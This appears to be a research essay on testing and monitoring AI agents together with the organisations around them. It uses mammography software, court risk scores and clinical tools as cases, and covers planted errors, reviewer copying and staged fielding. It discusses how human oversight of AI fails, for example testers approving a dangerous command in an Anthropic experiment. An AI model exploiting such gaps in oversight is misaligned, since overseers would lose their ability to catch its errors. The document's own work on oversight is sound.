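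If tested parts predict the whole, testers can work upwards from components to the complete system without repeating every test at each level. This assumption requires that each component behave in the assembly much as it did alone, and that testers know how the components interact. A team of people and software may meet neither condition. The restaurant's agent and its staff each score 0.900 alone, but together they can do better or worse than that depending on how the staff respond, and testing each separately could not show which.

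Even tests of the whole assembly may fail to detect small differences between arrangements. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between runs of the same system. If a new arrangement raised the success rate from 80% to 82%, testers would need about 6,000 independent runs of each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. That may be feasible for software, but not when every run requires a headquarters staffed by officers.

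The assumption about supervision holds only if a person understands what the system is doing, notices when something is wrong, and has the authority and time to stop it. Testing this is hard because faults are rare. Suppose an agent makes one bad proposal in every 100, and an officer checks 20 proposals an hour. To see how the officer handles 50 bad proposals, testers would have to watch for about 250 hours. They could plant ten bad proposals in every 100 and finish in 25 hours, but the officer would be much more alert than someone who rarely sees one.

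Richard and colleagues identify supervision as a problem but do not assess whether current methods can solve it, because the test documents they reviewed do not cover the methods needed to study people, and because nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much without a stable measure of how well the agent performs. This omission matters because organisations often answer doubts about the other seven assumptions by promising that a person will be in charge.

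### The envisioned world problem

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with technology, call a version of this difficulty the envisioned world problem (Woods and Dekker, 2000, *Anticipating the effects of technological change*). Designers build and test a tool for work as people do it now or as they imagine people will do it, but the tool then changes the work.

Woods and Dekker describe four ways predictions about a new tool go wrong. People imagine different futures for the same tool, and each version leaves out a lot of detail. The predictions often ignore what happened when similar tools arrived elsewhere, and advocates are too confident that the tool will have the effects they intend and no others. In the restaurant, the owner may expect the agent to help five buyers make better decisions, while the bar manager expects to stop ordering wine. Both would approve the purchase,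 and a trial in which all five buyers check their orders would not reveal the disagreement.

Miller and Feigh's *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, which includes a case study from human spaceflight, distinguishes what the technology can do from the state of the work. Before a restaurant trials an AI agent, it has old technology and old work. The trial combines new technology with mostly old work, because staff haven't had time to change their habits. Fielding the agent eventually leads to new technology and new work, a combination nobody has tested.

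The envisioned world problem is a reason to doubt a prediction, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low. Finding out which requires a record of what happened when people used a tool after testing it.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast cancer screening has such a record. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD in 1998. CAD is far simpler than an AI agent, but its benefit also depends on how people respond to it.

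Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, reported on 427 mammograms from women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms should have led to a recall, and the computer-aided detection software correctly marked 89 of the 115 (77%). Burhenne concluded that the software could potentially have helped reduce missed cancers by 77% without more recalls, since 14 radiologists had recalled 8.3% of women before the software was installed and 7.6% afterwards.

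Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003) made a similar estimate in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*. The software marked 80 (65%) of the 123 missed cancers that had warranted further tests. From this they calculated that the software would raise sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists find, from 75.4% to 91.4%.

Both estimates treat a correct mark as a cancer found. Writing out the calculation makes the assumption visible:

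Sensitivity with the software = s + (1 − s) × m × r

Here s is the sensitivity without the software, m is the share of missed cancers that the software marks, and r is the share of those marks that radiologists act on. With the figures from Brem and colleagues, the formula becomes 0.754 + 0.246 × 0.65 × r. Sensitivity is 91.4% if radiologists act on every correct mark (r = 1), but 79.4% if they act on a quarter of them. The software determines m, but r depends on the people using it. The formula assumes that radiologists still find every cancer they would have found unaided, though some may look less carefully where the software has marked nothing.

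Radiologists had good reason to ignore most marks, since they saw nearly 2,000 false ones for every mark that pointed to a cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks. A correct mark is easy to dismiss among so many false ones.

Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three parts of the United States began using CAD. All seven used ImageChecker, from the company R2 Technology. According to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000), Burhenne's study had evaluated a version of the same product. The results at the seven facilities were:

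| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Only the second and third rows changed significantly. More healthy women had further tests, and more women had biopsies. If the software had led radiologists to find 65% of the cancers they had been missing, sensitivity would have risen to about 93%. Measured sensitivity was 84.0%, with a confidence interval of 77.3% to 89.4%, which excludes 93%. The comparison is rough because some of the missed cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, so no software could have marked them.

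Later results were no better. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres. At the centres that adopted CAD, sensitivity did not change and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. At 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009, radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some tests with people had more mixed results. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* also describes a study by Freer and Ulissey, in which CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5% and raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists read each mammogram first without CAD's marks and then with them. If they took less care over the first reading because they knew another would follow, the gain would look larger than it was.

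In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists reviewed 120 cases. With the software, they identified cancer in 42.1% of readings of cancer cases, up from 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of the other cases, up from 16.9%. The extra false alarms were therefore partly foreseeable from this test. But about 26% of the test cases (31 of 120) had cancer, compared with about 0.5% of mammograms at the 43 facilities. Radiologists probably treat a mark differently when they expect cancer in one case in four than when they expect it in one in 200.

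The early estimates of which cancers the software could mark may have been accurate, but the argument that radiologists would then find those cancers failed. However, none of the comparisons between facilities was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the disappointing results. Inexperience with the software is probably not part of the explanation, because the results at the seven facilities were similar when researchers left out the first three months.

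### Testing AI together with a new division of work

A large Swedish trial avoided much of this problem by testing newer AI software as part of a complete workflow. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

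In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. Each mammogram with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and each with a high score went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the mammograms were read by only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

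| Measure | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant. The last row, the rate of cancers that appear between screenings, was the trial's main measure because these cancers include ones that radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if it raised this rate by no more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI met the standard but did not clearly reduce the rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

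Gommers and colleagues measured Y(AI, new division of work) − Y(no AI, old division of work), in the notation used earlier. They can't say how much of the difference came from the software and how much from the new division of work. A hospital that adopts both doesn't need to know, but the trial offers much weaker support for using the same software with one radiologist for every mammogram, including the riskiest.

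*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the Swedish trial with two other studies that used different arrangements:

| Study | Arrangement with AI | Comparison | Cancers found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish trial (MASAI) | One or two radiologists, depending on risk | Two radiologists | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI in place of one radiologist | Two radiologists | 4% more |
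| AI-STREAM, South Korea | One radiologist with AI | One radiologist | 13.8% more |

The review gives a combined estimate of 13% more but advises against using it, because the studies asked different questions. That advice is sound, since no hospital uses an average of the three arrangements. But the differences between the rows don't measure the effect of the arrangement, because the studies also differed in their patients and design.

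### Risk scores in court

US courts provide a second record. When police arrest someone, a judge decides whether the person must stay in jail until trial, and may require a payment, called bail, before release. Many courts now give judges a score that estimates how likely the person is to commit another crime or miss court.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used past cases to simulate what would happen if an algorithm's predictions determined which defendants to release. In one simulation, crime by released defendants could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or the number jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

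These figures estimate the outcomes if a court follows the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues did not claim that giving judges the scores would produce the same gains. They wrote that getting value from such predictions requires being clear about how predictions lead to decisions.

A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk score a mandatory part of every bail decision but let judges depart from its recommendation. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson analysed more than one million criminal cases and found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail, but release before trial increased only slightly. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

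The Intercept (2020) reports that, in the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. This is compatible with a small rise in releases overall, because many of these people would presumably have paid bail and been released anyway. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were returning to their earlier ways. A test that covered only the first few months would have measured at least twice the effect that remained about four and a half years later.

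The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers Kentucky and Virginia, found that many judges there also ignored the recommendations of risk assessment tools. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that the way courts have introduced these tools has limited their benefits.

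The comparison between the simulation and Kentucky is only suggestive, because Kentucky used a different tool on different defendants, and some of the gap may come from worse predictions in Kentucky. Judges who ignore a score aren't necessarily making a mistake either. They may care about things the score leaves out, such as how violent a future crime might be, and a simulation that counts all crimes equally would miss the benefit of their caution.

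One part of Kentucky's change comes closer to holding the technology constant. Between 2011 and 2013, the predictions judges received stayed the same, but the recommendations attached to them changed, which affected the judges' decisions. A test of the predictions' accuracy would have given the same result before and after the recommendations changed.

### What triggers a new test

If an organisation can change so much after a test, someone needs to decide when to test again. Legal rules on retesting mostly depend on whether the product or its purpose has changed.

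The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, calls for a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. If staff stop checking an agent's output, they have not modified the system, so this would probably not trigger a new assessment, even if it matters more than a software update.

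The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to competent people. A provider could therefore write the tested arrangement into its instructions, for example by requiring two radiologists for every high-risk mammogram. A hospital that used only one would break the instructions, but it would not have to repeat the trial. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

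US medical-device rules have a similar focus. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to its intended use. Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get planned changes authorised in advance. In ImageChecker's case, the FDA approved a change to the product's design or components in April 2000 and a change to its labelling in February 2002. But the benefit depended on how often radiologists acted on the marks, which was not a property of the device.

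The US military's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires further testing when a system changes after its initial operational test, to check that critical safety features still work. The directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to an agent that only plans operations or proposes transfers. Even for a weapon, if a commander halves the number of people supervising it, that may not count as a change to the system.

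Rules like these are practical because regulators can compare two versions of a program, while staffing and habits change every week, and nobody could field an agent if each change required a new trial. A workable rule for such changes would need a threshold, such as halving the number of people who review each decision, or switching from asking permission to acting automatically. Richard and colleagues propose a related solution, in which test evidence expires under conditions set in advance and a named owner is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

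### Operational tests with real users

Armed forces could reply that they already test systems with their intended users. US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Such a test measures the deployed system, including its operators, so it avoids the mistake, in cancer screening, of counting a cancer as found because the software marked it correctly.

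Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, recommend field tests for much the same reason. They argue that benchmarks, which score a model on fixed tasks, can't capture how people interpret and act on an AI system's output, and that this may be benchmarks' biggest weakness. Heather Frase worked on both this paper and the one by Richard and colleagues, so the two are not entirely independent.

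Operational tests reduce the error, but they can end before people's habits have settled. Refusals of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment fell within a single session, while the change in Kentucky took years. Test teams may also provide training and support that end with the test, and people may check the system more carefully when they know someone is assessing it.

A good test result can lead managers to reorganise the work, and the more convincing the result, the more likely they are to do so. Reading work fell greatly in the Swedish trial, and Lund University, where some of the researchers work, notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. In response, a health service might reasonably give each radiologist more mammograms to read, or train fewer radiologists. But the trial did not test screening with tired or less experienced readers.

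Early results from everyday breast screening are encouraging. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, with AI, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. These comparisons were not randomised, but they are evidence against assuming that gains from AI will disappear after fielding.

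The objection is therefore strongest when an operational test with real users lasts many months and the organisation keeps the arrangement it tested. It is much weaker when such a test is a two-week exercise with hand-picked officers, and the headquarters then cuts its staff and connects the agent to three more systems. Trials that vary the arrangement or continue after fielding can narrow the remaining gap between results in testing and in use.

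## How to test and monitor the agent together with the organisation

An organisation has to start measuring how people decide, talk and share information before the agent arrives, because afterwards it can't observe how they worked without the agent. If the restaurant's owner first counts conversations between the bar and the kitchen a month after fielding the agent, a low count could mean either that the agent replaced those conversations or that the bar and the kitchen never talked much.

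### A record of the work before the agent arrives

The owner could spend four weeks, which should include both busy and quiet ones, noting who decides each order, how often the kitchen, bar and floor exchange information, and who receives the bookings and stock figures. The owner could then use the ratios from the ELICIT experiments to turn these notes into one figure for each dimension. The owner should also record how many deliveries staff judge correctly and how quickly they do so.

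Questionnaires take less effort than observation. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) describes two that earlier researchers developed for military teams. In the first, members choose which of five patterns of work is closest to their own, ranging from people working alone to a whole team solving problems together. In the second, they rate how much each task depends on working with teammates, from 1 to 5. Different people gave similar ratings, and tasks designed to need more teamwork scored higher on both questionnaires. But the first measures how people believe the work flows, so the owner would still need to compare some answers with what people do.

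The record should also cover people who will never use the agent. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that a clinical AI tool can shift work from doctors to nurses or pharmacists without anyone acknowledging it. It recommends mapping who will use the tool, when they will see its output and what else they have to do at that moment, before and after the tool arrives.

### Scenarios that vary the arrangement

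Richard and colleagues suggest running the same scenarios repeatedly while varying how a group of agents is organised. A headquarters could do the same with its people. For the agent that proposes transfers of military units, it might vary who approves proposals, who may put questions to the agent, and who sees its proposals before a decision. Two options for each make eight combinations, but these four are enough for every pair of options to occur together once:

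| Who approves | Who may question the agent | Who sees its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | Approvers only | Approvers only |
| One officer | All staff | All staff |
| Two officers | Approvers only | All staff |
| Two officers | All staff | Approvers only |

A shortened grid like this relies on most faults needing only one or two particular settings to appear. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated this assumption for agents. Also, if teams in the short grid do better when all staff see the proposals, the cause may instead be a particular combination of the other two choices. Running all eight combinations separates these two explanations.

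Suppose each run gets a score, and the headquarters wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. It needs 63 runs with each option, or 126 in total, by the standard formula explained in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026). Running each of the eight combinations 16 times takes 128 runs, which is enough for all three comparisons. Finding out whether the effect of one choice depends on another would take about four times as many. The A2C2 experiment described earlier had only 10 to 14 runs of each structure, so it could reliably detect only differences of more than a full standard deviation.

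Few headquarters could staff 128 exercises, but a headquarters could use simulated staff to narrow the choice to two or three arrangements and then try those with officers. However, simulated staff may not develop the habits that matter most.

Varying the agent and the arrangement in the same experiment is also worthwhile. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a software team that can draft four changes a day, review five and integrate nine. The slowest step limits the team to four. An agent that doubles drafting raises output only to five, and raising review capacity to eight without the agent leaves output at four. Doing both raises output to eight, so testing them separately would miss most of the gain.

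Even a small exercise can expose problems with how a tool fits into people's work. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies and found one that tried its tool in simulation before live use. Fourteen doctors worked through written cases with software that predicts a tear in the aorta. The software was accurate and the doctors generally liked it, but they worried about too many alerts and disruption to their work.

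Researchers have varied the structure of human teams and of teams of software agents, but doing so systematically for staff who work with an agent is still largely a proposal. Scenarios also end within hours or days, so they are better at showing whether an arrangement can work than whether people will stick to it.

### Running the agent silently

In a silent run, the agent receives live information and the organisation stores the agent's output without showing it to the people doing the work. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend silent runs for checking how accurate a system is locally, whether it is less accurate for some groups of patients, and how many alerts staff would receive.

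Hospitals already test models by running them silently. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. It ran silently for six months in 2024, covering 1,052 admissions.

A silent run, in which staff never see the agent's output, can't reveal organisational effects because it prevents them. Staff can't approve the agent's proposals without reading them, ask it instead of a colleague, or lose skills by relying on it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hiding the software's output from radiologists eliminated the risk that they would defer to it. This made the evaluation safe, but it also prevented anyone from measuring how much the radiologists would defer.

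Before the tool in the earlier trials, Penda Health used a version that clinicians had to open themselves. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and gave the advice the top mark in 64, the next in 21 and a neutral mark in 14. The remaining case had too little documentation to assess. The team found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored advice that was correct and practical. A silent run could have produced these marks without showing that clinicians would often leave the tool unopened or ignore its advice.

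While developing the next version, Penda considered checking a visit only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back. In a silent run, the late advice would still have counted as correct.

Silent proposals are also a limited test for agents that act, because the restaurant's owner can judge single proposals but not a week of the agent's ordering. Suppose the agent silently proposes 10 kg of salmon on Monday and the chef orders 6 kg. On Tuesday the agent sees the fridge that the chef filled, so its next proposal responds to the chef's decision rather than its own.

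### Fielding the agent in stages

The next step is to give the agent to some teams and not others, and let chance decide which. When work depends on colleagues, it makes sense to assign whole teams, but then the number of people overstates how much the trial can show. Members of a team share a manager and a workload, so their results tend to be alike. Naqvi and colleagues give the usual correction:

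Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people in each team, and ICC is the within-team correlation, the share of variation in results that lies between teams. With 40 teams of 8 and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.10 = 1.7. The 320 people therefore provide about as much information as 188 independent people (320 ÷ 1.7).

| Teams | People per team | People in total | Equivalent independent people |
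|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 320 | 188 |
| 40 | 16 | 640 | 256 |
| 80 | 8 | 640 | 376 |

Doubling the number of teams helps far more than doubling their size. With half the teams in each group, the 40 teams of 8 could reliably detect a difference of about 0.41 standard deviations. Leaving out the correction would wrongly put that figure at 0.31. If each team has only one outcome, such as whether a headquarters met its objective, the trial has just 40 results.

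Managers may refuse to leave half their teams without the agent. In a stepped design, every team eventually receives it, and chance decides when:

| Teams | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Without | With | With | With | With |
| 11–20 | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| 21–30 | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| 31–40 | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

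In a stepped trial, more teams have the agent in later months, when people may also be busier or better trained, so the analysis has to separate the agent's effect from the effect of time. The figure of 188 does not apply to this design because stepped trials have their own corrections, as *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes.

The design can show whether the effect grows or fades over the first few months. From month 5 onwards, no team works without the agent, so the design can't measure changes that take years, such as the Kentucky judges' return to old habits.

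UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, used a stepped design to test an AI tool that writes clinical notes. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, the trial lasted 24 weeks and assigned 66 clinicians individually. HPN Online's *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reports that the tool saved each of them 30 minutes of documentation a day and that burnout scores fell. About 800 clinicians now use the tool, and UW Health still monitors it through a dashboard. Assigning individuals is reasonable for a tool that each clinician uses alone with a patient, but less reasonable for an agent that coordinates staff.

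Another option is to swap the groups halfway through. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a trial that assigned whole classes and switched an instructor's assignment if they took part for a second term. Instructors chose their measures of success before they learned their assignment, so they couldn't pick whichever made the result look best. Swapping suits courses because new students arrive each term. But staff who have worked with an agent for months can't forget what they learned, and may not resume the conversations they dropped.

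### When teams talk to each other

The agent may also affect teams that don't have it, which researchers call contamination. Suppose the agent raises accuracy by 6 percentage points in teams that have it, and by 2 points in the other teams because their officers phone friends who have it. The trial would then measure a difference of only 4 points, and would need 2.25 times as many teams to detect it as it would to detect the full 6.

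Contamination can also make an agent look better than it is. If teams with the agent stop answering calls from teams without it, the teams without it perform worse, and the gap between the two groups overstates the agent's benefit. Comparing each group with its own record from before the trial would help reveal this.

The Penda study assigned clinicians within each clinic to work with or without the tool, so both groups worked side by side. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which clinicians with the tool initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because they learned to avoid the errors that triggered it. They could have passed some of those lessons to colleagues without the tool, which would make its measured effect too small.

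Assigning whole sites reduces contamination but leaves fewer groups to compare. An army with 40 teams at five bases would have only five groups. It may do better to assign individual teams and record how often they contact one another.

### Overrides and their reasons

Once the agent is in service, the easiest thing to measure is how often people override it, but few studies report this. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies and found override rates in only four, ranging from 12% to 38%. It is impossible to say which rates were good without knowing how often the systems were wrong.

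The override rate can be misleading, as the delivery example shows. The careful staff overturn 2% of the agent's correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Since the agent is right 90% of the time, they override it in 7.8% of cases (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.60) and make the right decision on 94.2% of deliveries. Staff who overturned 7.8% of recommendations at random would have the same override rate but make the right decision on only 83.8%.

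The override rate is easier to interpret when people record their reasons. "The driver said the refrigeration failed" is information that the agent lacked, while "we always use the other supplier" may be only a preference. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* proposes examining reasons during a pilot. People in a hurry may pick the first reason on a list, so asking for a short written note on a sample of overrides is probably more useful than making people choose from a menu every time.

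When the AI and staff disagree, someone also has to decide who was right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each AI output, what defects it had, and whether anyone found them during the review or later. These records would help estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, though they would leave out any defects that nobody found. The paper rates the proposal's feasibility as low to moderate.

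The agent can also seem less accurate when people act on its warnings. If it warns that the fish will run out and the chef orders more, the fish doesn't run out and the warning looks false. Poursoltan and colleagues describe the same problem with software that predicts which patients are at risk, since treatment may prevent the predicted outcome.

### Errors inserted to test reviewers

Inserting known errors measures the catch rate more directly. Suppose the headquarters plants one bad transfer among every 200 proposals and blocks it automatically if an officer approves it. An officer who checks 160 proposals a shift would see 50 planted errors in about 60 shifts. If the officer caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Pooling several officers' results would be quicker but would hide differences between them.

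Much recent work on designing such tests concerns AI reviewers, and some of it should apply to people. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four versions of each scientific paper, one without inserted errors to reveal false alarms and three with about four errors each. Spreading the errors across the three versions keeps the papers realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors, but the first set was too easy to find, and making better ones required deleting text as well as adding mistakes. A headquarters could likewise remove a threat from an agent's summary during an exercise to see whether anyone notices.

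The catch rate also depends on how much a reviewer looks up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked short financial reports, some of which contained a wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one original figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not involve people. The most relevant result for human reviewers is still Anthropic's test, in which most of the 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command.

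An officer who spends 3 minutes on a fake proposal has less time for real ones, so the headquarters should not plant errors during emergencies. Officers who know that some errors are planted may also check more carefully, which would make the test less representative of ordinary checking but might improve the checking itself.

### Communication logs and unaided practice

Logs can show whether contact between the bar and kitchen has fallen since the agent arrived, but not whether the lost conversations mattered. Wang tried to reconstruct from public records how a software project reviewed three changes. The records contained 56 events, including eight reviews and 42 automated checks, but did not show who held which permissions, what reviewers read before deciding, or how much effort they put in. An organisation that wants to know these things has to record them as the work happens.

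Practice without the agent shows whether people could manage if it failed. In colonoscopy, such practice is still mainly a recommendation, although the Norwegian trial measured doctors' performance after removing the software. A hospital would need roughly 810 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%. A single doctor's practice sessions may maintain a skill, but they include too few cases to show whether it has declined by that much.

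### How review arrangements limit the evidence

Wang's September 2026 paper is about how organisations of people and agents improve their ways of working, including the procedures they use to judge whether a change has helped. Wang calls this recursive organisation improvement, and uses one of the paper's two simulation studies to examine what an organisation can find out under different review arrangements.

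In one example, an agent makes a proposal and three other agents review it. Each is right 90% of the time, and in a tenth of cases they are bound to be all right or all wrong together. The reviewers see the proposal before judging, and may copy it:

| | Reviewers never copy | Reviewers copy 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers agree with the proposal | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| All reviewers agree, when the proposal is wrong | 10.1% | 59.6% |
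| The majority decision is wrong | 3.5% | 9.6% |

Suppose a commander decides only the disputed cases. About 90% of the wrong proposals would reach the commander without copying, but only about 40% would with it. The commander's decision record would omit the rest, so reviewing it couldn't reveal how many errors the reviewers had agreed on.

Even a complete record of votes may not show why a reviewer agrees with a proposer. Suppose each is right 90% of the time. In 80% of cases, the reviewer might copy the proposer, or the two might share the same errors. If they judge independently in the remaining cases, both are wrong 8.2% of the time under either explanation, and the pattern of votes is identical. Hiding the proposal until the reviewer has judged would lower that figure to 1% if the cause is copying, but would change nothing if the cause is shared errors. The organisation can distinguish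 these two causes only by recording some of the reviewer's judgements before the reviewer sees the proposal.

Wang therefore separates an override, which changes the current decision, from an audit, which measures how well the arrangement works. The restaurant's owner could keep the head chef's right to override the agent and have someone check a random sample of the orders that everybody accepted. Without the sample, the owner would have evidence only from orders that someone questioned.

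These results follow from assumed rates of error and copying, so they show what could happen rather than how often it does. They also show more about the effect of seeing a proposal early than about that of authority. Wang proposes a field experiment that would vary both, and would change the rights to escalate and override separately.

### When evidence expires

Test results should have an expiry date even if nobody reports a change. In Wang's other simulation, an organisation repeatedly chose between three ways of working. While conditions were stable, keeping all the old evidence raised the average value of a task from 0.452 to 0.480. In another version, the worst way of working became the best halfway through. An organisation that kept all the old evidence earned 0.483 per task in the final rounds, compared with 0.722 for one that used only recent evidence.

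A change of roles or staff can make evidence out of date sooner. Richard and colleagues describe a rule for groups of agents: adding or replacing one reopens the question of whether the whole group is safe, and testing the newcomer alone does not settle it. The same reasoning applies to people. A headquarters might adopt rules such as these:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Six months have passed | A sample of scenarios and planted errors |
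| Half the approving officers are new | Planted errors, with the new officers |
| Fewer officers share the same number of proposals | Planted errors, at the new workload |
| The agent may act without approval | Scenarios, then staged fielding |
| Allied staff gain access to the agent | Scenarios that include them |

The thresholds in the table are guesses. Richard and colleagues say that how much change should prompt a new test is one of the main unresolved problems. Existing advice tends to focus on the software. For example, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering revalidation after changes to the model, its instructions or its permissions, but does not mention changes of staff.

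Richard and colleagues also describe keeping a frozen copy of the tested agent and periodically giving it a sample of live inputs. If the copy and the fielded agent respond alike while results get worse, the cause is probably in the organisation or its environment. This comparison would help the restaurant's owner work out why the agent's orders now include too much fish, but the method is still a proposal for military agents.

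### Costs and objections

Monitoring the organisation means monitoring its staff. A log of who contacts whom can reveal friendships, complaints and union activity, even if it leaves out the text of messages. Staff who distrust the monitoring may switch to private phones, and the log would then show a fall in contact even if they were talking as much as before. The organisation could count contacts between teams instead of individuals, delete the details after a fixed period and keep the results out of performance reviews.

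Large-scale analysis need not expose individuals. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed over 17 million ChatGPT messages from more than 1,500 organisations in *How Organizations Use AI*, using what they describe as a privacy-preserving method. Because their data cover only what people ask ChatGPT, they don't show what people have stopped asking each other.

Testing can also cost more than it is worth. Wang compared continued testing of review arrangements with keeping three reviewers who judged without seeing one another's answers. Continued testing led to fewer errors in all six simulated settings, but in five of them its cost exceeded the benefit. An organisation could test heavily at first and after major changes, and rely on small samples in between.

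Real emergencies are too rare to provide much evidence. If a headquarters handles ten without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Exercises can supply more cases, but officers usually know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

Richard and colleagues point out that some evidence appears only in service, so waiting until everything is known would mean never fielding an agent. Waiting also does harm if the agent would have prevented mistakes. But a promise to monitor can become an excuse for fielding too early, and even medicine has little experience to draw on. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of clinical AI after its development, with limited evidence from live monitoring.

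Fielding the agent in stages is useful because the organisation can still change its mind. For example, it might decide in advance not to give the agent to the other thirty teams if the first ten catch fewer than half of the planted errors. The first ten can give it up too, but only if they can still do the work without it.
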